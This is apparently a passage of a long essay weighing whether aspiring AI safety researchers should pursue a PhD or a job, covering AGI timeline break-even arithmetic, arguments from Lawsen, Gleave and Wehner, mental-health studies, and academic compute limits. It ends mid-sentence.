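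Lawsen then estimated how much of a career's value would remain after a six-year delay if the person's work would be worth nothing once AGI arrived. The forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the question's definition and a 41% chance that it was still about six years away or more. If it hadn't already arrived, the delay would therefore keep about 45% (41/91) of the career's value, and it would be worthwhile if it made the person a little over twice as effective. Lawsen didn't trust the forecasts enough to recommend using that figure, and he thought the extra uncertainty made it even less sensible to plan around one date.

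He also thought a PhD was more like an entry-level research job than more years of school. Collin Burns, the Open Phil fellow who later worked at OpenAI, had produced a notable paper by the second year of his PhD. People who skip the degree often spend their first couple of years learning the basics too.

Lawsen did allow that timelines matter in some ways, because if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and academics find it harder to work on the newest models. He also thought it was a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into the work.

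Tristan Cook, replying to Lawsen, accepted the points about medians and fit but disagreed with the title. Forecast dates had moved closer over the previous few years, so Cook thought fewer people should be doing PhDs and the "personal fit bar" should rise. Lawsen answered that centrally deciding what share of people should do what is usually a bad way to allocate talent. But applicants can each raise the bar for themselves without central planning. Timelines can still decide borderline cases even if fit matters more for most people.

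Adam Gleave estimated that becoming a research lead, someone who proposes research directions and decides how to respond to results, typically takes about five years. The path therefore looks unattractive if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) is likely within five years. If it is ten years away, a new research lead would have about five years to contribute.

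One reader objected that "within ten years" is different from "in ten years", since AI that will probably come within ten years could come in one. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. A PhD that made someone's research three times as good could still be the better choice, even if it halved the time they had to do that research.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, and only show how the trade works. Suppose a research job produces 1 unit of useful research a year. A PhD student produces 0.6 a year for five years and 1.5 a year afterwards. If useful human research lasts T years from the start of the degree, and T is more than five, the totals are:

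Job: T

PhD: 5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × (T − 5)

A PhD breaks even with the alternative after nine years, so a student who starts in September 2027 would come out ahead only if useful research continues past September 2036. If the degree takes 5.7 years, the American median, the break-even point is just over ten years.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. This table gives the break-even point, in years, for a five-year PhD.

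| Output per year during the PhD | 1.2 a year afterwards | 1.5 a year | 2 a year | 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

The top row could describe a student whose advisor's grant leaves little time for safety, and the bottom row a student who works on safety from the first year. If a PhD tripled the quality of someone's research, as the second reader supposed, the break-even point would fall to six years. But people also improve in jobs. If five years in the job raised someone's output from 1 to 1.25, the break-even point in the original example would move from nine years to 13.

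Nobody knows T, so the example needs probabilities. Suppose useful research is equally likely to last 4 years or 20:

- If it lasts 4 years, the job gives 4 units and the PhD 2.4.
- If it lasts 20 years, the job gives 20 units and the PhD 25.5.
- On average, the job gives 12 units and the PhD 13.95.

The PhD does better on average because it is never more than 2 units behind the job, and it is that far behind only if research ends just as the student graduates. In the long case, its advantage grows by half a unit every year.

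The same thing happens with a smoother forecast, in which useful research has the same chance of ending each year if it hasn't ended already. Starting the PhD is then better on average if the chance of research outlasting the degree is above 4/9. At that threshold, the median time until research ends is 4.3 years, less than half the nine years needed when the date is certain. Lawsen was right that a median alone is not very informative, since a student could think research will probably end before they graduate and still do better on average by starting.

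### Does early research count for more?

The example values a unit of research in 2028 the same as one in 2045. Benjamin Todd, replying to Lawsen in 2023, thought this left out much of the reason for urgency. He estimated that the safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. Each extra person adds less to a bigger field, so work done a year earlier is roughly 10–20% more valuable.

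Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten years. Todd thought that, all else equal, a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade later.

In the version with a constant yearly chance, a 10% loss of value for each year of delay raises the break-even median from 4.3 years to about ten. With a 20% loss, the job is better than the PhD however long research lasts. Someone who accepts Todd's upper figure has a reason to take the job even if they expect AGI in 2060.

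Lawsen replied that researchers will understand advanced AI better just before it arrives, which makes late work more valuable. Lawsen also argued that research done after AGI probably still has some value, especially by Metaculus's definition of AGI, and that if a field grows mainly by adding junior people who need direction, research leads may become more useful as it grows.

The last of these seems the strongest. The number of full-time technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 26% a year. That is even faster than Todd expected the field to be growing by the time the danger arrived, so the value of one more contributor may be falling quickly. But experienced mentors are scarce, and a PhD might turn someone into one. Todd's discount therefore applies fully to a student who would finish as another contributor to other people's projects, and much less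 to one who would finish able to supervise.

If advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 4 years or in 20, the job and the PhD are equally valuable when work in the 4-year case counts about 3.4 times as much as work in the 20-year case. One argument for a weight like that is that the world will be least prepared if AI comes early, so each person's work matters more. Another is that people can see more clearly what will help if AI arrives in three years than if it arrives in thirty.

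Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, questions whether short timelines deserve extra weight. "Leverage" here means the impact a strategy would have if a given timeline turned out to be true, regardless of how likely that timeline is. Tsvi's view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is that people working on existential risk already put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

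Even 3.4 is a low threshold by Todd's 2023 estimate. If his range for a ten-year gap is about right, work done in a four-year window is easily worth that much more than work done 15 or 20 years from now.

### Choosing one scenario to plan for

Some people deal with the uncertainty by picking one scenario and acting as if it were true. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, which probably dates from around 2023 because it mentions AGI arriving that year as a possibility, turned this into a procedure. "Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option that scores highest. The steps are:

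1. Write down a probability for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write the plan you would follow if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by its probability, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

The exercise is useful for people who drop everything for a short-term project without the skills to add much to it. But the last step is misleading because it values each plan only in the future it was made for. In the worked example, the job plan scores half of 4, or 2, and the PhD plan scores half of 25.5, or 12.75. That puts the PhD ahead by about six to one, but averaging each plan over both futures gives 13.95 for the PhD and 12 for the job. The procedure leaves out the 20 units that the job would also produce if AI came late. Even if the case where AI comes soon counts 3.4 times as much, the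 procedure still favors the PhD by almost two to one, although the two plans are then worth about the same.

The title has a "~" because a cautious person might blend the plans. Scoring every plan against every date and adding up the results is an easy way to fix the calculation without blending.

Readers raised other problems. One suggested using 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead, because they thought advanced AI would probably arrive within five years. Another had often heard aspiring researchers say that they would have no impact if timelines were short, so they might as well do a PhD. This reader thought such people underestimated what they could do quickly, especially in governance and outreach. Forecasts had also kept moving earlier, so a plan based on today's forecast might already be too slow. If everyone followed the procedure into a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime.

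By 2026 Todd was recommending something between the extremes. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May, he described three scenarios:

- Companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and perhaps AGI by 2028–2030.
- Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher to the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

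Todd thought that younger people should generally plan for advanced AI arriving slightly later than in the shortest timelines, because their ability to help is still growing quickly. Someone with ten years' experience in government might be 10 or 100 times as useful as a new graduate. Established people can focus on short timelines, since they have less to gain from further preparation.

Todd's advice supports a few years of preparation, which could mean a short research programme, a job with a good mentor or a short European PhD. A student who starts an American PhD in September 2027 will, at the median pace, finish in mid-2033, probably after the automated researcher of Todd's middle scenario has arrived. An Oxford student who finishes in 2031 might finish just before it arrives. The advice therefore supports the full American degree only for a student who expects to do useful work before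 finishing, or who thinks the third scenario fairly likely.

### Starting a PhD and leaving if things change

Students can leave a PhD if AI moves faster than they expected. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which makes starting less risky. People with jobs can likewise apply for a PhD later if progress slows.

The table extends the worked example by assuming that people find out after two years which case they are in. A student who leaves at that point takes a job at 1 unit a year. A worker who decides to apply needs another year to get a PhD place.

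| Plan | Useful research lasts 4 years | Lasts 20 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job throughout | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| PhD to the end | 2.4 | 25.5 | 13.95 |
| PhD, leaving after two years if the case is short | 3.2 | 25.5 | 14.35 |
| Job, starting a PhD after three years if the case is long | 4 | 24 | 14 |

The option to leave the PhD early adds 0.4 units to its average. With that option, staying in a job throughout becomes the better plan only if work in the short case counts more than 6.9 times as much, compared with 3.4 times without it. Taking a job first and starting a PhD later does nearly as well as the PhD with an early exit, and does better once work in the short case counts about 1.9 times as much. But that plan depends on getting a place in 2029 or 2030, and admission has become harder.

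The table optimistically assumes that people find out in time. Lawsen noted that if the news is that AGI has arrived, it's too late to switch. A student also has to act on the news, which is harder than it sounds.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is an account by someone who left a technical safety PhD in Germany. Before starting, the writer resolved to reassess the PhD later and leave if it was no longer right. When the time came, the writer was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed the research would have much impact. The writer says leaving "turned out great", and thinks many more students should quit but don't, because they feel they would be failing or letting people down. Students who want to keep the option open could set a date in advance to reassess and write down what would make them leave.

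Leaving has other drawbacks. The student gives up the doctorate, though American departments often award a master's along the way, and a foreign student may lose the right to stay in the country. The advisor loses someone they have spent two years training, perhaps just as the student was becoming productive. The freed money can pay for a new student the following autumn, but an advisor who has lost two safety students to AI companies might reasonably choose a robotics student over the next safety applicant, who would not be told why.

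A commenter on the German account argued against encouraging people to leave. The commenter thought a PhD was the easiest way for someone without one to get research funding, and that students could still attend fellowships and training while enrolled.

The account includes a point in favour of PhDs that the worked example leaves out. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will usually hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas a university might have given the PhD place to someone with no interest in it. If the next-best applicant for the job would produce 0.7 units a year, taking the job adds only 0.3, while the student's 0.6 could all be additional. The argument is strongest when the advisor works in another field, because a safety advisor would probably have found another safety student. It is weaker if the rejected job applicant goes on to do useful safety work elsewhere.

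### Will AI do the work a PhD trains people for?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who applies this December would be in the first year of the degree at that point, still taking courses and choosing an advisor.

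OpenAI claimed less in the announcement than the name implies. It said that "people still set our research priorities", and Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, and an intern with that record would need a lot of supervision.

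Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. According to Qureshi's (2026) summary of Todd's interview, Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd thought that many people inside the labs would agree. Some of the best forecasters he knew gave a 10% chance of this happening during 2026.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gave 2038 as his median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

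Clark and Ord are forecasting different events, so their dates conflict less than they seem to. If labs automated AI research in 2028 and progress then hit other limits, both could be right. People at the labs see the newest tools first, but they work for companies that have promised investors rapid progress. For a student who starts in September 2027, Ord's median falls a little after the nine-year break-even point in the worked example, which makes the PhD slightly more likely than not to be worthwhile. Clark's forecast makes that unlikely, unless safety research by people stays useful for years after AI can do AI research.

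How AI affects researchers depends on which parts of research it learns to do. Todd compares them to radiologists. People have predicted for years that AI would replace radiologists, yet more of them are employed than before, and they earn around $500,000 a year in the US. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that does this part makes them more productive without replacing them. Todd expects many jobs to go through a phase of rising productivity and pay, then decline once AI can do the whole job.

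Running experiments is the part of research most like the image analysis, while deciding what to test is more like the rest of the job. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they examined useful. A PhD that teaches a student to choose problems therefore trains them for the part that AI does worst, whereas one spent writing code to an advisor's specification prepares them for work that may disappear before they graduate. With agents to run the experiments, someone with good judgement might produce far more than 1.5 units a year, and at 3 units the break-even point falls from nine years to six.

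Automation also threatens jobs at labs, the alternative to a PhD. A new graduate's first job at a lab often involves carrying out other people's ideas, which is the work companies are trying hardest to automate. Automation is therefore a better argument against PhDs and jobs that consist mostly of such work than against PhDs in general. If AI also learns research judgement, neither route will be worth much beyond what the person did before then.

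Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and has a PhD in AI, is more sweeping. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD." He expects problems such as applying AI to robotics to be solved by then, and thinks students would do better to study a niche such as AI for biology, or perhaps not to take a degree at all. Even if he is right about robotics, solving how to make AI capable doesn't solve how to keep it safe, and safety could become more urgent as other problems are solved.

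### What people are choosing in 2026

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety students on whether AI timelines have changed their plans. The growth in applications since 2022 suggests that most computing students aren't put off. But a weak job market could explain much of that growth, and few of the applicants want to work on safety.

Individual accounts support both answers. In *Why a PhD in AI Now?* (April 2026), a developer explained leaving a comfortable job to study human-centred AI at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. A friend who works in technology had worried that the move came "about 10 years late".

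Some advisors no longer resist when students want to leave. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Fore about a student with no professional experience who dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. Hoffmann saw "no reason to force them to keep going" once students can get the job they want. Safety students who plan to leave if timelines look short are relying on similar offers still being available in 2029. If OpenAI meets its target, its automated researcher will by then have been competing for the same work for about a year.

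## Does a PhD train better researchers than a job at a lab or nonprofit?

A PhD with a good advisor is probably the better training for someone who wants to lead research, and a job on a strong team is probably better for most other safety work. People on both sides of the debate accept much of this, but they disagree about how often advisors are good, how much room a job leaves for a person's own ideas, and whether the strong researchers who come out of PhDs would have been strong without one. Nobody seems to have compared the two routes with data, so most of the evidence is the experience of people who took one of them.

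### The case for a PhD

Adam Gleave argued in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that many people who want to become research leads are wrong to skip the degree. He did his PhD at Berkeley and now runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research.

He starts from the premise that few people in the field can come up with a new line of research, judge whether it is promising and teach others to do the same. A research lead also has to be a competent engineer or, in theoretical work, a strong mathematician, but plenty of people are. Research taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, is rarer.

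Gleave thinks people develop taste only by trying many ideas and finding out which ones work. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, so someone working alone learns whether their judgement was right about twice a year. An experienced mentor can often tell in one conversation how promising an idea is and explain why, so a student who brings a proposal every week gets an answer every week. Over time the student learns to predict what the advisor, other professors, postdocs and senior students will think. Gleave considers students well on the way to leading research once they can do this and still find that their own judgement differs.

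A rough calculation gives an idea of how good the advisor has to be. Over five years, one experiment every six months gives ten results, while weekly meetings for 50 weeks a year give 250 opinions. Suppose that half of all ideas work, that experiments always give the right answer, and that the advisor is right with probability *a*. Information theory measures how much a piece of news reduces uncertainty, in units called bits. Each experiment is then worth one bit, and each opinion is worth:

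1 + a log₂(a) + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The formula gives zero for an advisor who is right half the time, because that is no better than a coin toss. The 250 opinions are worth as much as the ten experiments if the advisor is right about 62% of the time. If the student has a new idea only once a month, the advisor has to be right about 74% of the time to match the ten experiments.

So the advisor doesn't have to be brilliant, especially since students also learn from the reasons behind an opinion, which the calculation leaves out. But the calculation assumes that the advisor is predicting what the experiment tests. An advisor who is very good at predicting which papers a conference will accept may teach the student little about which ideas are true or useful for safety.

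Gleave also likes the incentives. An advisor's reputation depends partly on how well their students do, so the advisor wants them to publish their own work and get good jobs. Because students have to publish, they learn to write for machine learning researchers outside the safety community, who may then take safety more seriously. Three to five years of funding is enough time for two or more ambitious projects that might fail. He admits that many students waste the freedom on cautious, incremental work, and that others struggle with the lack of structure.

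Gleave recommends learning the skills of a research lead in stages:

1. Begin with other people's projects, which need not be about safety, under someone with plenty of time, such as a junior professor or a postdoc.
2. Keep a list of ideas meanwhile, and write up the best ones as proposals of a page or two. Ask safety researchers whether each would matter if it worked, and other AI researchers whether it could work.
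3. After a year or two, switch to the best of those ideas and work more independently.
4. Gradually combine individual projects into a research agenda.

### What he doesn't claim

Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Someone who wants to be an excellent contributor to experiments will learn faster as a research engineer on a great team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, project management or operations. If the field's current approaches were more or less sufficient, it wouldn't need many new research leads, and the most valuable work would be carrying out those approaches on a larger scale.

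The quality of the place also matters more than its type. He thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety, so he suggests applying for both jobs and PhDs and comparing the offers.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a different shortage. It takes technical talent to be the field's bottleneck, because few organisations outside the frontier labs and some academic groups can carry out difficult alignment work quickly. It looks for competent engineers and researchers in IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. If technical talent is the main shortage, the field needs people whom a company can train faster than a university can. The two shortages could easily exist together, and a research lead makes little progress without people to run experiments. Neither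 Gleave nor the consulting paper's introduction gives figures for how many leads or engineers are missing.

### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an account by someone who left a German PhD, makes the opposing case. The writer is almost certainly Jan Wehner, who answered readers' questions about it on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to IAPS's *Jan Wehner* page, he was a PhD candidate at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. He describes his arguments as "somewhat hot takes" and is less confident that they apply outside technical safety research in Germany.

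Like Gleave, Wehner thinks quick feedback matters most for learning, but he thinks PhDs often provide too little of it. A project lasts months or years, and the student may finish it long before finding out whether it succeeded. Students often work alone and may meet their supervisor once a week. The supervisor has many other students on different topics and may not be an expert in the student's own. In a company or nonprofit, people usually check in with their manager more often and have a team to learn from.

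He also thinks academia teaches people to pursue the wrong goal. In his experience, academics often ask whether an idea would make a publishable and popular paper, not whether it would make AI safer. Publication then depends on peer review, which he compares to a random number generator. Gleave and Wehner are describing the same pressure, which can lead a student both to write more clearly and to choose a less useful project.

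Wehner also complains that academia is far from the places where AI is being built. People inside a company quickly learn which safety problems have come up and what evidence would convince decision-makers. He thinks academics often invent a problem, convince themselves that it is important and spend years on it, and that most of the resulting papers have no effect outside academia. He acknowledges that this style of research sometimes produces breakthroughs, and that nobody should expect a company to adopt fundamental research straight away.

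A biosecurity graduate student at MIT raised a similar worry in *How to PhD*, warning that students who lose track of what matters may finish five years behind everyone else in how they think about the problem. The writer also found new PhDs a little "less grown up" on average than people of the same age who had spent those years working directly on a problem. The PhDs had less practice at taking full responsibility for solving something real. This is one person's impression of acquaintances in another field, but it at least compares people of the same age. Critics and defenders of the PhD often compare new graduates with themselves at the start of the program, though they would have learned something in five years anywhere.

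Wehner still sees several good reasons to do a PhD. The first, which is also Gleave's main one, is that students can have ideas, watch them fail and come up with better ones. Wehner thinks they couldn't do this if a boss told them what to work on. A PhD may also be the best option for people who have tried and failed to get a safety job, or whose visa situation rules out many employers. It is necessary for becoming a professor, and it may help people rise in some organisations. Wehner recommends Gleave's essay to readers who want more of the case for a PhD.

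### How often a student gets useful feedback

Wehner's complaint about weekly meetings is odd given Gleave's minimum of an hour with a mentor every other week, which is about half what a student with one good meeting a week gets.

People who disagree about whether a PhD or a job trains better researchers seem to have different kinds of feedback in mind. A manager who checks in every day is usually asking how a task is going, which helps a researcher learn to carry out research well. An advisor who discusses a student's own proposals is teaching the student to choose what to work on. A manager who does both would be better than most advisors, and an advisor who only asks when the paper will be ready is no better than an ordinary manager.

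A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology doubted that students get much practice at choosing research. They estimated that developing and evaluating research programmes usually takes up less than 1% of a student's working time, and thought most advisors were too stressed to spend much time on training. Over five years at 2,000 hours a year, 1% is 100 hours, which is surprisingly close to Gleave's minimum of 130 hours over the same period. A student may need only a hundred or so hours of good training, in which case it matters a great deal whether the advisor provides them.

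Nobody has measured how common good advisors are. Gleave and Wehner both tell applicants to check by asking an advisor's students, so they disagree more about how often a careful applicant will end up with a good advisor than about how valuable a good advisor is.

### How much freedom jobs allow

Gleave's main objection to jobs is that junior researchers often can't choose their research. He thinks managers at industry labs often set the agenda and give junior staff few chances to explore their own ideas. Safety nonprofits such as Redwood, Apollo and METR often have fixed agendas too, and may employ mostly junior researchers who can't offer much mentoring. Research assistants in universities also usually carry out someone else's project, though a professor can write them a strong reference for a PhD.

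Commenters who knew the labs gave mixed reports. One had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after teaching themselves and publishing papers with little mentoring. They had spent a substantial amount of time there on their own research directions, with advice from a manager and many colleagues, but warned that their case was unusual. Another thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills as well as most PhDs do, and probably somewhat better, but had a vague sense that engineers at DeepMind had less chance to develop those skills than engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic. A third, who knew Google and DeepMind through friends, doubted that the companies' incentives and structure suited training researchers from scratch.

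Labs differ enough in these ways that "a job at a lab" is really several options. An applicant can ask an employer, as they would ask an advisor's students, when a junior person last worked on their own idea and what happened to it.

PhD students aren't always free to choose their research either. Wehner warns against positions where a professor has hired the student for a specific project. A student on a restrictive grant may have no more say over the research than an engineer on a friendly team.

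Gleave's argument also relies on students having both freedom and close supervision, which don't always occur together. He says students can work on almost any topic if their advisor is hands-off, but the weekly feedback that develops taste needs a closely involved advisor. Some advisors do both, letting students choose a topic and then arguing with them about the choice every week. Students with a hands-off advisor, however, may get the freedom without the training. They would need to find feedback elsewhere in the department, so Gleave's advice to learn from several good researchers is particularly important for them.

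### Are strong researchers made or selected?

Gleave's impression is that most research leads at the industry labs have PhDs. But Wehner reports that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic do not have graduate degrees.

More examples are easy to find on Gleave's side. Owain Evans, who runs the safety nonprofit Truthful AI, has a PhD from MIT. Samuel Bowman was a professor before he joined Anthropic. Jason Koeller, who leads a FAR.AI team that uses models' internal workings to make them safer, has a Berkeley PhD in theoretical physics, according to his page on the nonprofit's website. But he also co-founded a battery company and went through the Anthropic Fellows Program, so it is hard to say which experience prepared him to lead.

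A few examples of successful researchers without PhDs can show that a PhD isn't necessary, but not how much it helps. Even a full count of research leads with PhDs would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the people first hired had them. Suppose 80% of a lab's research leads have PhDs. If 80% of the people it hired ten years earlier also had them, PhD holders were no more likely than anyone else to become leads. If only 40% did, PhD holders were six times as likely. No such figures seem to be public.

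Even a large gap wouldn't prove that the degree taught graduates anything, because departments choose people who might have done well anyway, as Gleave conceded, and some employers may promote people because of the title. As with the fellowships, a better test would compare applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff, though many of the rejected applicants would have done a PhD somewhere else.

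In the meantime, it seems reasonable to think that both selection and training matter. The self-taught OpenAI researcher shows that some people can develop without a PhD. For a typical applicant, it matters more whether they have already shown that they can learn research without much supervision. Those who have can give less weight to Gleave's argument.

### Working for a year or two first

Both sides favor working before a PhD. Gleave thinks a year or two as a research contributor can be a good start even for someone who plans to become a research lead, because people learn engineering faster and better in a company. In many good academic labs, new students spend their first years working closely with senior ones anyway. Someone who arrives with engineering skills may be able to skip that stage.

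Wehner suggests doing an internship, a short research programme or a job first, partly so that people find out what they want from a PhD and whether they need one. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, a guide to AI PhDs in general, recommends one to three years in industry first, saying that applicants then arrive "with sharper questions and better taste". One of the readers who defended PhDs against Wehner also recommended a normal job first, to tell a real interest in research from a reluctance to leave university.

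Gleave advises people who plan to work before a PhD to check that the job will lead to publications and a strong reference, since an engineer whose work is all confidential may have little to show an admissions committee. Someone who leaves an industry salary for a PhD stipend will also feel much poorer, even with savings, whereas a student coming straight from an undergraduate degree will feel richer. He suggests keeping to a fairly strict budget while working, so that spending doesn't rise to match the salary.

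This advice, like Lawsen's, treats the PhD as one early job among several. Linda Linsefors, who did a physics PhD in Grenoble, took the same view in *Should you do a PhD* (2020) and thought nobody should do one just for the diploma.

### Independent research as training

Independent researchers avoid the bad incentives of companies and universities, but they usually work alone and without a mentor, and Gleave thinks both are serious problems. People advise even entrepreneurs, who are unusually self-motivated, to find a co-founder. Gleave thinks anyone who believes isolation won't affect them is probably fooling themselves.

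Without a mentor, researchers also have to develop each idea far enough to see for themselves whether it works. This may slow them down only a little in interpretability, where they can often run an experiment on a small model and see the result quickly. It slows them down much more in areas where experiments take a long time to build, or where no experiment can settle the question.

One commenter disputed that mentors are hard to find, arguing that MATS adds many good ones every six months and that plenty of experienced researchers are glad to give 30 minutes a week. Another replied that MATS placements last only a few months, while developing research taste probably takes years. The first commenter guessed that many mentors would gladly continue afterwards, but knew of no figures on how often they do. Even 30 minutes every week would only just meet Gleave's minimum.

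Some people do succeed at independent research. In *Reimagining the PhD*, Asparouhova describes more than four years of studying how people produce open source software, which ended in a book. She called this her own version of a PhD. Her research was in economics and anthropology, though, where one person can finish a project with interviews and time, and she had a job at the software company Protocol Labs for at least part of that period.

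For most people, independent research works better after they have trained as researchers than as a way to get that training. Gleave suggests asking whether you already have most of the skills the project needs, whether you have done well before with little accountability, and who will mentor you and for how many hours. Wehner is much keener than Gleave on alternatives to the PhD, but still calls independent research "a very risky path" and says most people struggle on it.

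### Training for governance research

The argument about research leads applies less well to AI governance. Researchers can rarely test a policy idea with an experiment, so expert opinion is often the only feedback they get, in a university or outside it. People in government may judge better than a professor whether a proposal is practical, but a professor is more likely to notice a weak historical comparison or a bad statistical method.

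The freedom that Gleave values is also easier to find in politics and philosophy departments. Wehner thinks the degree gives people more credibility in governance than in technical work, but he entered governance without finishing his. He left his PhD, spent a winter as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and then joined a think tank's team on frontier security. The published research from his PhD presumably helped, which is a reason to start a PhD but not necessarily to finish it.

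### Mental health

One commenter told Gleave that almost everyone they knew who decided against a PhD did so for personal reasons or because of AI timelines, not because they doubted the training. The commenter's first objection was that PhDs are depressing and badly paid. Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is "notoriously bad", though he enjoyed his own PhD. Wehner was unhappy during his and blames the conditions. Students often work on hard problems alone with little management, wait months for any encouragement, and can lose a project overnight when someone else publishes first.

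Surveys have found very high rates of anxiety and depression among graduate students. In *Evidence for a mental health crisis in graduate education* (2018), Teresa Evans and colleagues surveyed 2,279 graduate students, most of them doing PhDs, using standard questionnaires. They found moderate to severe anxiety in 41% and depression in 39%, compared with about 6% for each in the general population. But students chose whether to respond to the invitations, which went out on social media and by email, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. The general population is also a poor comparison for someone choosing between a PhD and a skilled job.

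Levecque and colleagues used a better comparison in *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (2017). They gave a 12-question screening test to 3,659 PhD students in Flanders, and about 32% scored as at risk of a common psychiatric disorder such as depression. That rate was higher than among highly educated employees and more than twice the rate among highly educated people in general. The test measures distress rather than diagnosed illness, and a single survey can't show whether the PhD caused the distress or people prone to it were more likely to start one.

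Keloharju and colleagues used Swedish health records in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (2022). They found that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. These rates are far below survey figures, partly because many people with symptoms never seek treatment. The students still did worse than similar people who had not gone to graduate school. By following both groups over time, the researchers attributed about 80% of the difference to being in the programme.

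The Swedish study is the best guide of the three. It suggests that a PhD harms some people's mental health, but less often than the survey figures imply. The problem may be worse elsewhere, because Swedish PhD students are usually employees with a salary and benefits. None of the three studies looked at AI safety students or compared them with people at safety organisations. Gleave's impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may be doing as badly as PhD students, and that people in structured jobs with good managers often do better. If he is right, someone who avoids a PhD to protect their mental health would do better to look for a structured job than a grant to work alone.

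The Flemish researchers also found that problems were linked to the supervisor's leadership style, the demands of the work and how much control students had over it. Applicants can ask about these before accepting an offer. Gleave suggests that anyone unsure whether they would enjoy a PhD should first try university research through a thesis or a short job as a research assistant. Wehner adds that enjoying a master's thesis is limited evidence, because a PhD lasts several times as long and often has a different supervisor and topic.

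## What safety research can a PhD student do without a lab's models and computers?

A PhD student can do most kinds of published safety research with a few processors, a model that anyone can download and a modest budget for using commercial models. Universities have too little computing power to train models as large as the labs'. A grant can buy more computing power, but companies don't give outsiders access to unreleased models or to the internals of their best models, such as Claude and GPT.

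### How much computing power academics have

Researchers train and run AI models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. One reported waiting two or three days for a turn on the university's machines.

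That survey is small and dates from April 2024, but larger counts of papers give similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in papers about large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. The true number is probably a little higher, because 46% of the authors they could check had used more GPUs than their papers reported. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 11.7% of the 2025 language processing papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

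Companies now publish little about their training runs, so the clearest comparison is with a model from 2024. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 16,000 H100 GPUs and reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours. A student running four H100s day and night would need about 880 years to match that total. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, or more than fivefold each year, so the gap has probably widened a lot since 2024.

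Students can still train small models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s (an older data-centre GPU) could train a 1-billion-parameter model in 18 days but would take 170 days to train one with 6.9 billion. The smaller model would be enough for a first test of, say, whether removing dangerous material from the training data stops a model from learning it.

Most research doesn't involve training a model from scratch. Students usually study how an existing model behaves or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small amount of new data.

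### What companies let outsiders see

A student who studies a commercial model usually pays to use its API, which takes in text and returns text. The API doesn't give access to the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and interpretability researchers need both.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access lets them use the model with minimal information about it, grey-box access adds substantial information and partial access to the model's internals, and white-box access gives them full access. Even evaluators whom companies invite to test their models get inconsistent access, and often have days instead of weeks. A PhD student normally has only black-box access, and only once the model is on sale.

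Open-weight models are the main alternative to a lab's private models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models, study their internals and change them.

### Which topics are within reach

The best evidence on what safety research needs comes from *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis of papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. Its author had a language model score 477 of them by how far the main result depended on the most capable AI of the time:

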